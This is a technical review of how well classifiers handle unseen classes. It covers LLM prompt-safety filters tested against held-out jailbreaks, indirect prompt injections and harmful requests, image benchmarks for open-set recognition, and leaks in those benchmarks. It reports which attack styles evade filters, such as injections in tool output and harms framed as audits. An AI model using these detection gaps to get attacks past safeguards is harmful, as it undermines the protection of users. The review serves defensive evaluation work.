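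| Language model | Cross-validation | Leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the share of malicious-benign pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Part of this increase may come from pooling scores from classifiers trained on different data, since a score of 0.3 may mean something different for each classifier.

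The loss in accuracy varied greatly among datasets. On SafeGuard, a mixture of benign prompts and attacks, accuracy was 97.9% when other SafeGuard prompts were in the training data and 96.7% when none were. On another mixed dataset, from the contributor jayavibhav, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. On the Enron emails, which are ordinary business messages with no attacks, it fell from 99.2% to 82.6%. The extra errors on the emails were false alarms caused by unfamiliar but harmless text rather than by a new kind of harm.

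How well a classifier detects attacks from a left-out dataset also depends on the language model it is built on. InjecAgent is a collection of prompt injections hidden in the output of software tools. When it was left out of training, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks. The one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none, although its cross-validation AUROC was 0.998.

A different cutoff recovers some of the loss. Lowering it from a probability of 0.5 to 0.01, which is equivalent to adding 4.6 to the "unsafe" logit, raised the F1 score from 0.793 to 0.848. F1 combines recall, the share of malicious prompts that the filter catches, with precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are malicious:

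F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Adjusting the cutoff is much like using the constant that restores accuracy on absent classes, and it has the same weakness. Fomin needed labels from the left-out data to find the best cutoff, which ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another.

### Leaving out whole categories

A leave-one-dataset-out test may not remove a kind of harm, because another dataset can contain the same kind. Fomin therefore also left out whole categories. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B:

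| Category | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Accuracy drops by a large amount only on the harmful requests. Other tables in the paper give their starting accuracy as 67% to 70%, but the drop is large whichever figure is used. The category consists of two datasets, AdvBench with 520 requests and HarmBench with 400. Their activations are more similar to each other than to those of other datasets, so training on one probably helps the classifier recognize the other.

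The remaining training data still included dangerous subjects in disguise, such as a jailbreak in which two fictional bots discuss how to make botulinum toxin. It mainly lacked plain, direct requests, which is partly a difference in form, so the 44.6% does not measure accuracy on a new kind of harm.

The small drop for jailbreaks isn't strong evidence that the classifier can handle a new category either. Fomin's jailbreak category contains two datasets, but at least two of the mixed datasets also include jailbreaks and seem to have stayed in the training data. For indirect injections, the average combines a rise and a fall. Accuracy on LLMail, a set of attacks in emails, rose by 9.9 points when the other two injection datasets were also missing from training, so accuracy on those two together must have fallen.

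Detection rates can vary more within a category than between categories. When only the tested dataset was left out of training, the classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench but 42.8% of HarmBench, both sets of harmful requests. Reading the activations four tokens later (a token is a word or word fragment) raised the detection rate on HarmBench to 65% but lowered it on LLMail from 71% to 29%. The average rate for "harmful requests" or "injections" is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on a new dataset.

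### Dataset shortcuts

One explanation for the gap is that the classifiers learn to recognize datasets instead of attacks. Of the 17 datasets left after Fomin merged two similar ones, six were entirely malicious and five entirely benign. Knowing which of those 11 datasets a prompt came from is enough to label it, and a classifier trained to identify the dataset from the activations was right 89.1% of the time.

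To look for such shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at once. Each feature should ideally stand for one concept. Naming the dataset from these features was even easier, with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin then trained a malicious-or-benign classifier on them, retrained it with each dataset left out, and computed each feature's retention:

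retention = the lowest value, over all left-out datasets, of (weight without that dataset) / (weight with all datasets)

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the data, about 1.9 when most datasets are removed one at a time, and 0.1 when one particular dataset is removed, its retention is 0.05. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is at most 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts. The share depends heavily on the cutoff, ranging from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

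A feature can have low retention without being spurious. If only one dataset contains attempts to steal a password, even a feature that detects password theft perfectly will lose its weight when that dataset is removed. The largest group of shortcuts, six features, came from Mosscap, the study's main source of such attempts. All the Mosscap prompts share one set of instructions to the model, so the six features could reflect either the kind of attack or those instructions.

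Deleting all 14 shortcuts only lowered the average AUROC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

A second experiment removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identify the dataset. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points on average, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing the directions that identify the dataset should have helped if they contained only irrelevant information about the source. Fomin concludes that the information that identifies a dataset partly overlaps with the information that identifies an attack, but doesn't treat this as proof of a causal link.

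Fomin tried seven remedies, including giving small datasets more weight and penalizing the classifier for using the source. None changed average accuracy by more than 2 points. Single-class datasets don't fully explain the accuracy gap between the two kinds of test, because the gap still averaged 12.5 points on five mixed datasets.

### Removing topics from one dataset

Much more encouraging results come from Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. Their filter is a small text classifier that labels a prompt and marks the words that make it unsafe. They trained one version, with 86 million parameters, on all of WildGuardMix, a dataset that divides unsafe prompts into topics. They then trained another after removing every example of four randomly chosen topics. These are the F1 scores on those topics:

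| Topic | All topics in training | Four topics removed |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the filter learns general signs of unsafe behavior instead of memorizing words specific to each topic. In another test that supports this, the same filter trained on WildGuardMix flagged only 5.6% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). The same design trained on another dataset, AEGIS2.0, flagged 40%.

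But most of the removed topics were similar to topics that stayed in the training data. The filter trained without "false or misleading information" was still trained on a separate topic about causing material harm through misinformation. Fraud overlaps with cyberattacks and private information, which also remained. Copyright, the topic with the large drop, is not obviously similar to any other topic on the list. With only four topics, this pattern is merely plausible, but it fits the idea that a filter recognizes new harms through features they share with known ones.

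The F1 of 62.2, which Islam and Surdeanu call reasonable for an unseen topic, may mean that the filter caught only 45% of the copyright violations, down from 77% with full training. That would be the case if the copyright test contained only unsafe prompts, since no false alarms would be possible and precision would be 100%. Islam and Surdeanu don't report how many prompts each topic had, so the differences between topics could also be partly due to chance.

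The filter had not seen the removed topics, but it had seen their style, because the training and test prompts came from the same dataset. Any wording common to that dataset's unsafe prompts would have helped with the missing topics too. Training on a different dataset lowered the score more. On the full WildGuardMix test, the same design scored 86.9 after training on WildGuardMix, 75.6 after AEGIS2.0 and 66.7 after ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot requests. The datasets differ in topics, style and what their annotators count as unsafe, so these drops have several possible causes.

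### Familiar harms in new wording

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared the accuracy of safety filters on prompts from public datasets and on 145 newly written prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones. WildGuard-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell least, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

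The new prompts mostly put familiar harms in a respectable setting, such as a security audit or a research project, so the study mainly tests a new style of prompt rather than new kinds of harm. In one prompt, the writer claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get into the company's vendor database. Some labels are debatable, since a real vendor could ask the same question.

The two sets of prompts aren't directly comparable. Of the new prompts, 135 were harmful and 10 harmless, while more than a third of the public ones were harmless. A filter that labels every prompt safe would therefore score above 33% on the public set but only 7% on the new one. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% on the public set to 24.8% on the new one. That lower score means it caught between 19% and 27% of the new harmful prompts, depending on how many of the ten harmless ones it got right. It caught 21.8%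 of all harmful prompts, public and new, so most of its apparent drop could come from the different mix.

Most of Qwen3Guard's drop remains after the same calculation. It caught 82.0% of all harmful prompts but only 29% to 36% of the new ones. Young suggests that its developers may have trained it on the public prompts, but acknowledges that this isn't proven and that the new prompts' unfamiliar style could also explain the result. The margin of error on the new set is about 8 points, far less than the drop. A larger concern is that Young wrote attacks that seemed likely to succeed, so the 33.8% doesn't estimate performance on ordinary traffic.

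Young also tested whether a filter's accuracy depends on the template used to present the prompt, and suggests that stable accuracy across templates may indicate an ability to generalize. Qwen3Guard's results are evidence against this. Its accuracy varied by only 1 point across seven templates, the smallest range of the five filters in that test, but it had the largest drop on the new prompts.

### Uneven coverage in existing filters

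Existing filters do much better on some kinds of harm than on others. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 filters on prompts that language models generated from more than 150 written policies, including platform rules, professional codes and laws. On prompts based on Instagram's rules, the average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. About half the prompts in the collection are unsafe, so a filter that flagged everything would score about 0.67.

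A new version of a safety filter can improve on some kinds of harm and get worse on others. Between the first and fourth versions of Meta's Llama Guard, the F1 score on Instagram misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But on prompts based on the European Union's AI Act, the score fell from 0.478 in the second version to 0.053 in the fourth.

Fomin found similar differences between kinds of attack. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks and 27.4% of indirect injections, with false alarms on 3.0% of benign prompts. At the same false-alarm rate, Fomin's own classifier, tested on datasets left out of its training, caught 63.9%, 55.6% and 60.4%, respectively. Llama Guard was trained mainly on harmful content, so part of this comparison tests it on a task it wasn't built for.

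These differences don't show what happens when a category is missing from training, because neither study controlled what the filters had trained on. A low score can also reflect a disagreement about the rules. If a filter's developer permits something that Instagram bans, answering "safe" is correct under the developer's policy but an error under Instagram's. Image classifiers rarely have this problem, because what counts as a fox doesn't vary between websites.

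### Filters that read a written policy

Some newer filters take their rules as input at the time of use. The operator lists the forbidden categories, usually with definitions, in the filter's instructions, and the filter checks each text against the list. To cover a new kind of harm, the operator adds a description of it, much as a user of CLIP adds a class name.

Zheng and colleagues built RSafe on a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it a policy and a text, had it reason step by step, and rewarded it for following the required format and reaching the right verdict. They tested it on WildGuardTest, the test portion of WildGuardMix, which had not been part of its training. RSafe's F1 score rose from 0.772 with its usual list of categories to 0.823 with WildGuardTest's own categories in the instructions. The model was the same both times, so the improvement came from the text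 of the policy.

This shows that a better-matched policy helps on a new dataset, but not that the filter can handle a new category. RSafe's usual list already had 18 categories, and Zheng and colleagues didn't remove any kind of harm from RSafe's training data or report separate results for harms missing from that list. Clearer definitions of familiar harms could explain the whole gain.

Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) came closer to a direct test in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*. They work at Roblox, an online gaming platform that bans some unusual things, such as asking for donations and directing users to other sites. Their filter, Roblox Guard, receives a policy with each text. Language models generated much of its training data, writing prompts based on Roblox's own policy. The full filter had an F1 score of 79.6% on Roblox's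 test, while a version trained only on public datasets scored 20.3%, even though it also received the policy.

A description was clearly a poor substitute for examples here, but other differences may also have lowered the score. Removing the generated data cut the training set by 45%. The reduced version couldn't produce valid answers on another benchmark, HarmBench, so its problems went beyond unfamiliar rules. On BeaverTails, a public dataset that remained in its training data, the score fell only from 87.3% to 85.3%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 66.3% on Roblox's test, which suggests that a capable model can apply much of an unusual policy without special training.

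Fomin tested a general model with different instructions, which isolates the effect of naming a category. Llama-3.1-8B judged whether prompts were attacks, with no training for the task:

| Instructions | Indirect injections caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| General request to classify | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Indirect injection named | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Three examples included | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Role of a "security analyst" | 93.0% | 18.9% |

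Naming the attack doubled the detection rate and reduced false alarms, but the judge still missed three quarters of the attacks. Adding three examples to the instructions helped more, though the category is then no longer completely new to the judge. In the security-analyst role, the judge caught nearly all the attacks, partly because it flagged prompts more readily. It also flagged far more harmless prompts, including 91% of the benign emails in one dataset.

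These experiments support writing a new category into the policy as a quick first measure, but not relying on the description alone. The models tested are small or date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about how well the strongest models of late 2026 can apply a written rule. Zheng and colleagues point out that the operator has to recognize the new harm and be able to describe it, which is true for any model. Until the operator can do both, the filter can catch that harm only if it resembles harms the filter already covers.

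## Designing and checking a test with held-out classes

The result of a held-out class test depends on which classes the tester removes from the training data. The test can also be meaningless if a supposedly unseen class was in the training data, or if the test images show objects from the training classes.

### Choosing the classes

Many older tests used unseen classes that were too easy. In one, a network trains on airplanes, cars, ships and trucks and must then recognize bees and porcupines as new. As Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, point out, such a network may be reacting to low-level differences between the two sets of pictures, not to new kinds of object. Their Semantic Shift Benchmark is meant to avoid this. In three of its four parts, all the classes are varieties of one thing, and the unseen ones come from the same dataset as the training classes. These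 are the numbers of classes:

| | Training | Easy unseen | Medium unseen | Hard unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 100 | 32 | 34 | 34 |
| Car models | 98 | 76 | – | 22 |
| Aircraft models | 50 | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |

The hard classes are the ones most similar to the training classes. Each bird photo comes with labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues calculated how often each attribute occurs in each species, then graded the unseen species by how closely their attributes match those of any training species. For ImageNet, they used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree, and added up the steps through the tree from each unseen class to each of the 1,000 training classes.

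Adding up the steps from an unseen class to every training class can obscure its close resemblance to one of them. Suppose one unseen class is 2 steps from a single training class and 20 steps from each of the other 999, for a total of 19,982. Another is 15 steps from each of the 1,000 training classes, for a total of 15,000. The second class counts as harder because its total is lower, although only the first closely resembles a training class. The method used for birds doesn't have this weakness.

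Similarity affects the result much more than the number of classes does. On ImageNet, the hard classes gave an AUROC 5 to 6 points lower than the easy ones, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen unseen classes lowered it by only about 0.6 points. AUROC is an average over unseen-class images, so adding random classes makes it more precise but doesn't change its expected value. More classes still make the test more likely to include one on which the model fails badly. If the tester draws them at random, they also tighten the bound on the share of failing classes.

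If testers use a detection score to measure how similar the unseen classes are to the training classes, an argument that similarity affects detection becomes circular. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, the independent researcher Vishnu Bindu Balachandran retracts an earlier finding for this reason. The finding was that detectors fall further short of a classifier trained with labels as the unseen classes get closer to the training classes, with a correlation of −0.79. But closeness was measured with a detector's AUROC. With an independent measure, the correlation was −0.035.

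Dietterich and Guyer found that training on fewer classes makes unseen ones harder to detect, so a test that holds out half of the classes, as the bird, car and aircraft tests do, may make the final model look worse than it is. Holding out a few classes at a time and repeating the test with different ones avoids this problem but takes more training runs.

Researchers using the older benchmarks usually average results over five random splits into training and unseen classes. The Semantic Shift Benchmark has one fixed split. Papers that use it often report the spread over several training runs, but these runs differ only in their random seeds, so the spread leaves out the effect of choosing different classes. That effect was large in the experiments with missing digits. A tester who averages over splits should also report the result for each split.

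Tuning needs its own unseen classes. *SphOR* (2025) notes that the benchmark has no validation set, so a developer who tries many settings and keeps the best one may be fitting the method to the test classes. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) solves this by tuning on pictures from other datasets. A developer who builds a new test can instead set aside some of the held-out classes for tuning and test on the rest only once, at the end.

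Pre-training can also spoil the test by exposing the network to the held-out classes. Bird classifiers often start from a network trained on ImageNet, which includes some of the benchmark's "unseen" classes. Vaze and colleagues therefore started from a network trained without labels on Places, a collection of scene images. Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, faced the same problem with CIFAR-100. They held out five kinds of flower because they found no flower species among the classes of their pre-trained networks. However, if the concern is classes that are absent only from fine-tuning, pre-training on the held-out classes is appropriate because it matches how the classifier will be used.

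### Scoring labels and rejections together

AUROC measures how well a score separates training classes from unseen ones, but ignores whether the model labels the training classes correctly. The open-set classification rate curve, which Dhamija and colleagues introduced in 2018, combines the two. For a threshold θ, it plots these rates against each other:

correct classification rate = (training-class images with the right label and a score above θ) / (all training-class images)

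false-positive rate = (unseen-class images with a score above θ) / (all unseen-class images)

Suppose five photos from training classes have familiarity scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and the model labels all of them correctly except the one at 0.90. Four photos from unseen classes score 0.97, 0.85, 0.50 and 0.40.

With a threshold of 0.88, the model accepts three of the five training-class photos and labels two of them correctly, so the correct classification rate is 2/5, or 40%. It also accepts one of the four unseen-class photos, a false-positive rate of 25%. With a threshold of 0.55, it accepts all five training-class photos, four of them with the right label, and two unseen-class photos. The second point on the curve therefore has a correct classification rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 50%.

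The area under the whole curve is usually called OSCR. If each training-class photo is paired with each unseen-class photo, OSCR is the share of pairs in which the training-class photo has the right label and the higher score. Here that is 11 of 20 pairs, or 0.55. AUROC also counts the pairs in which the mislabeled training-class photo has the higher score, so it is 14 of 20, or 0.70. OSCR cannot exceed AUROC or the accuracy on training classes.

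The area gives equal weight to all parts of the curve, including those few developers would use, such as thresholds that accept half of the unseen inputs. Bahavan and colleagues therefore also define the correct classification rate at a false-positive rate of 5%. Both measures suit novel classes because they count only rejection as correct for an unseen class. The seen-unseen accuracy curve is better for absent classes, which have a correct label.

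### Results by difficulty

Recent methods still do clearly worse on the hard classes. The table shows results from Bahavan and colleagues for one of their strongest combinations, which trains the features of each class to form a tight cluster and then uses the maximum softmax probability as the detection score:

| | Accuracy on training classes | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard | OSCR, easy | OSCR, hard |
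|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 77% | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Aircraft | 86% | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Cars | 93% | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Ordinary cross-entropy training gave AUROCs of 0.73 on the easy bird species and 0.68 on the hard ones. The better method therefore gained about 9 points on the easy species and only 4 on the hard ones. For aircraft and cars, it also gained more on the easy classes than on the hard ones. An average over all the unseen classes would hide how little the method helps with lookalikes.

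In 2021, Vaze and colleagues reported higher AUROCs on this benchmark than the 2026 figures. They got 0.88 and 0.79 for birds, using the maximum logit and a network that labeled 86% of the training species correctly. Both groups started from networks trained on Places, but Vaze and colleagues used one trained without labels and Bahavan and colleagues used one trained with them. That difference may explain much of the gap, and it means the two papers' results are not comparable even though they use the same held-out classes.

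Some reported improvements are also too small to be strong evidence for a method. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the right class to the others, and the new part of the 2026 method adjusts this separately for each training image. On the hard birds, this adjustment raised the AUROC from 0.722 to 0.726, about as much as the results varied between training runs. The largest gain in the paper, 4.7%, is a relative increase in OSCR, from 0.645 to 0.675.

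### An "unseen" class that the network had trained on

Balachandran traced the AUROC of 0.326 to a faulty benchmark. The classifier in that test sorts documents into types such as memos, forms and résumés. The detector switches off random parts of the network, records in 77 numbers how the features respond, and computes a Mahalanobis distance from those numbers. It usually rated memos, which were supposed to be the unseen class, as more familiar than the other documents.

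The detector was right, since the network had trained on memos, and memos were also among the examples that defined "familiar" for the detector. A test builder looking for a difficult unseen class can easily choose one the network has already trained on, because the most similar classes are often in the training data.

Balachandran first replaced the memos with advertisements, a type the network had never trained on, and the AUROC rose to 0.936. The more direct correction was to remove all memos from the training data and retrain the network. These are the AUROCs on memos, averaged over five training runs:

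| | Memos in training | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| The 77-number detector | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the features | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Linear classifier trained with labels | 1.000 | 0.985 |

In total, Balachandran retrained 35 networks, 20 on documents and 15 on newsgroup posts, and the below-chance scores disappeared.

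We can look for such leaks without retraining the network by checking for the pattern in the bottom row of the table. Like the oracle of Li and colleagues, the linear classifier learns from labeled examples of the supposedly unseen class. If the network has trained on that class, its features already separate the class almost perfectly, so the linear classifier does very well. The detectors, which have no labels, do badly because the class is among their familiar examples. Balachandran's rule is to suspect a leak if the labeled classifier has an AUROC of at least 0.95 and the best detector is below 0.65.

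If an unseen class is truly difficult, the labeled classifier should also score lower. When posts about Mac hardware were the unseen class, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, and the labeled classifier reached only 0.882. The network had never learned to separate these posts from similar ones, so the rule correctly did not flag this case.

Balachandran tested the rule on two network designs, each trained once on CIFAR-10 and once on CIFAR-100. The rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks. Both misses involved the CIFAR-10 class "cat", one in each design. The rule also passed 31 of 32 clean cases. The one false alarm came from a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 pictures as the unseen ones. This pair is hard because CIFAR-100's narrow classes cover much of what CIFAR-10's broad ones contain. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 70% to 97% for leaks caught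 and 84% to 99% for clean cases passed. They may still be too narrow for other models, because the cases come from only four trained networks.

Balachandran then applied the rule to 24 standard pairings of a trained network with a collection of unseen pictures. The rule flagged only the hard pair that had caused the false alarm in the validation. This is good evidence that standard image benchmarks are free of this particular leak, but they can still have other faults. Two of the pairings that passed used STL-10 as the unseen pictures for CIFAR-10 networks, although the collections share nine of their ten classes. Those pairings mostly test whether a detector reacts to familiar classes in new pictures.

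The rule can also miss cases where the network has trained on the "unseen" class. In 20 of the clean cases, the network had trained on the class, and Balachandran had removed it only from the detector's familiar examples. The rule passed all 20, which is correct if the test concerns only what the detector counts as familiar, but not if the class is supposed to be new to the network. When Balachandran applied the rule to the network's ordinary features instead of the 77 numbers, it flagged even the original memo leak in only two of five runs.

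A more reliable check is to fit the detector twice, with and without the suspected class among its familiar examples. In the validation, the best detector's AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.78 with the class included and between 0.81 and 1.00 without it. The comparison also exposes the leak that the rule missed, which involved cats in one of the networks. Leaving cats out raised the AUROC from 0.775 to 0.992. The comparison works on the network's ordinary features but was unreliable on the 77 numbers.

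Neither check can replace a search of the training data, but that search is impossible for many large models. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that nobody outside the developer can choose truly novel classes for models such as CLIP, because the pre-training data aren't public.

### Test images that show training classes

The opposite fault is a test image that counts as unseen but shows an object from a training class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of 12 collections that researchers use as unseen pictures for ImageNet classifiers. These are the shares that showed an ImageNet object in some of the collections:

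| Collection | Images showing a training class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, ImageNet, easy | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, ImageNet, hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the classes overlap. For example, "hayfield" images in Places show hay, which is an ImageNet class. In other images, the familiar object appears by chance, like a zebra in a picture from the texture class "striped". A tester can find overlapping classes by comparing lists of names, but has to look at the pictures to find objects that appear by chance.

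Test images that also contain an object from a training class penalize better networks. One shows a flying fox, an unseen class, with oranges, a training class, in the background. A vision transformer recognized the oranges, and the test counted its confidence as a mistake. The weaker ResNet-50 labeled the picture "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the test counted as a success. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images, the false-positive rate fell by more than half in some cases. In the Species dataset, more than 85% of the images that a strong detector appeared to get wrong contained an ImageNet object.

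The contamination also casts doubt on the ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. A perfect detector would treat familiar objects in the easy "unseen" images like any other familiar objects. It would rank 53.4% of those images no better than chance and the rest perfectly, for an AUROC of 0.534 × 0.5 + 0.466 × 1 = 0.73. The network that Vaze and colleagues tested scored 0.79. If the estimate of 53.4% is right, part of its score must have come from treating familiar objects as unfamiliar. The easy classes have more of these images than the hard ones, so the real difference in difficulty may be larger than the measured 5 to 6 points. The survey didn't cover the bird, car and aircraft tests.

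Bitterwolf and colleagues built a clean replacement, NINCO, which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves, with a network's five most likely ImageNet labels on the screen to remind them what to look for. They chose the classes to be varied and difficult, and note that no one can draw a random sample of all the concepts a classifier might be shown. A bound that assumes randomly sampled classes therefore doesn't apply to results on NINCO.

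### New classes or new kinds of picture?

Even when every test image shows a new class, a detector may react to another difference, such as the camera or style. The test then mixes covariate shift (these other differences) with semantic shift (the new class). Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to separate the two in *ImageNet-OOD* by taking unseen classes from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way as those of the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes.

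Most of their work went into removing doubtful classes. They removed every class that contains a training class or belongs to one, such as "frozen dessert", which contains "ice cream". They removed all living things because everyday and biological categories overlap in ways that WordNet doesn't record. For example, pictures of "herbivores" include cattle. They also removed classes that a network could reasonably treat as familiar. A classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned to tell animals from vehicles, in which case a cat isn't clearly new. Finally, they spent 26 hours checking images by eye for easily confused pairs such as violins and violas. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes both this collection and NINCO as benchmarks for ImageNet classifiers.

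Yang and colleagues then compared these images with ImageNet-R, which shows familiar classes in new styles. They matched groups of images from the two collections by their distance from the nearest ImageNet picture. At similar distances, newer detectors reacted more strongly to familiar objects in a new style than to new objects. In one example, zooming in on a photo of an ostrich left the network's label unchanged but lowered the photo's rank among the unseen-class images by 38% to 40% on two of the detection scores.

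Across 13 networks, the newer detectors were barely better than the maximum softmax probability at finding new classes in this collection, so their better results on earlier tests may come partly from reacting to new kinds of picture.

A good test takes its held-out classes from the same source as the training classes, so that mainly the class changes. It should also include familiar classes from a new source, to measure false alarms, and unseen classes from a new source, because both changes often occur together in use. In experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues, existing methods for finding novel classes tended to perform poorly when the novel class made up a small part of the inputs, so a test with equal numbers of familiar and novel images may overestimate performance.

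### Predicting performance from the training classes

Held-out class tests take a lot of resources, so it would be useful to predict their results from measurements on the training classes. Accuracy on those classes helps to rank networks by how well they detect unseen ones. Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC on the older, small benchmarks. On ImageNet, across different network designs, the correlation was 0.88 for the hard unseen classes and 0.63 for the easy ones.

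The correlation only indicates which network is likely to have the higher average AUROC, not how high that AUROC will be or which classes the network will miss. The car classifier in the results above labels 93% of training-class photos correctly, yet its AUROC on the hard classes is only 0.82.

Accuracy is a worse guide to how well the features separate new classes from each other, which is what matters for absent classes. Dyballa and colleagues fine-tuned six pre-trained networks on 15 classes, then clustered images from five other classes by their features and compared the clusters with the true classes. As training went on, accuracy on the training classes rose, but the grouping of the new classes often stopped improving and in most networks got worse at least once. In some networks, an earlier layer separated the new classes better than the last one did.

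Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), looked for a better predictor in the geometry of the features. The feature vectors of each training class form a cloud, and they use this formula to describe how easily a linear classifier can separate the clouds:

α = Ψ × (1 + 1/R²) / D

Here α is roughly the number of classes the classifier can separate per feature dimension. R is the effective radius of the clouds, and D is the effective number of dimensions each occupies. Ψ is higher when the network has compressed the clouds without waste. Halving D doubles α if nothing else changes, so a network can make its training classes easier to separate by squeezing each into fewer dimensions. But this may discard details that new classes would need.

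To test the idea, Chou and colleagues trained many networks on CIFAR-10, froze their features and trained a new linear classifier on CIFAR-100's classes. In five network designs, accuracy on the new classes had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.95 with D on the training classes, and of 0.12 to 0.76 with accuracy on the training classes.

They then took 20 public network designs, each with two sets of trained weights, and used the geometric measures to predict which set would do better on nine other datasets. These predictions were right 73% of the time, compared with 37% for predictions based on ImageNet accuracy. But with only two sets to choose from, always picking the one with lower ImageNet accuracy would have been right about 63% of the time. The geometric measures do add information, and they beat that simple rule by about 10 points.

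Results on detection seem to suggest the opposite. When Bahavan and colleagues applied their method to four training objectives on three datasets, it made the classes more compact in 11 of 12 cases and spread them farther apart in all 12. Detection also generally improved. In the one case where the classes didn't become more compact, results on the easy unseen classes got slightly worse.

These findings can both be true. Compact clouds leave more empty space between the training classes, so an image from a new class is more likely to fall outside all of them. This helps a detector reject new classes as a group, but compression can also remove the details that distinguish one new class from another. A developer who mainly expects novel classes may therefore want different features from one who expects absent ones. The geometry can help developers choose between networks before a test, but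 it doesn't give an error rate for any unseen class.

### A step-by-step assessment

Suppose a clinic wants to assess a classifier that names skin conditions from photos. Bahavan and colleagues give the example of a tool trained on five conditions that assigns a sixth to one of those five. The figures below for the clinic and its classifier are invented.

The tester starts by listing the output space. There are hundreds of skin conditions (*Derm1M*, 2025), and the two test sets in *SkinFlow* (2026) cover about 200 disease categories without assuming a fixed list. The clinic's doctors list 60 conditions they expect the classifier to handle. The list should also state which patients, body parts and cameras it covers. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call such limits the operational design domain and distinguish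 inputs outside it from inputs inside it that the training data barely cover. For a European car, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain, but a rare European sign is inside it, so the car has to handle it.

Next, the tester separates absent classes from novel ones. The classifier has outputs for 50 of the 60 conditions, but the fine-tuning data include photos of only 42 of those 50. The eight conditions with outputs but no photos are absent, and the ten without outputs are novel. Anything not on the doctors' list, such as a tattoo, is also novel. The tester also checks whether the eight absent conditions appeared in pre-training, because the held-out conditions should match them on this.

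The held-out conditions must come from the 42 with photos. The tester chooses six, and dermatologists grade their similarity to the other conditions before anyone sees a result, with three graded near and three far. The tester holds out one near and one far condition at a time, which leaves 40 for training. Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, shouldn't be paired with ordinary moles, because that would remove from training the class that makes melanoma difficult. If the clinic's data lack a whole group of related conditions, the tester should also hold out such a group, since related examples left in training can hide a weakness, as they did for safety filters.

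The tester then retrains the classifier, starting from a network that meets the same pre-training requirement. For each pair of held-out conditions, one version keeps their two outputs, which makes the conditions absent, and another deletes the outputs, which makes the conditions novel. Training each version three times for all three pairs takes 18 runs. The held-out conditions must also be missing from the tuning data and from the examples that define "familiar" for the detector. Someone also has to check the photos for conditions that the labels omit, because a photo labeled "eczema" may also show a mole.

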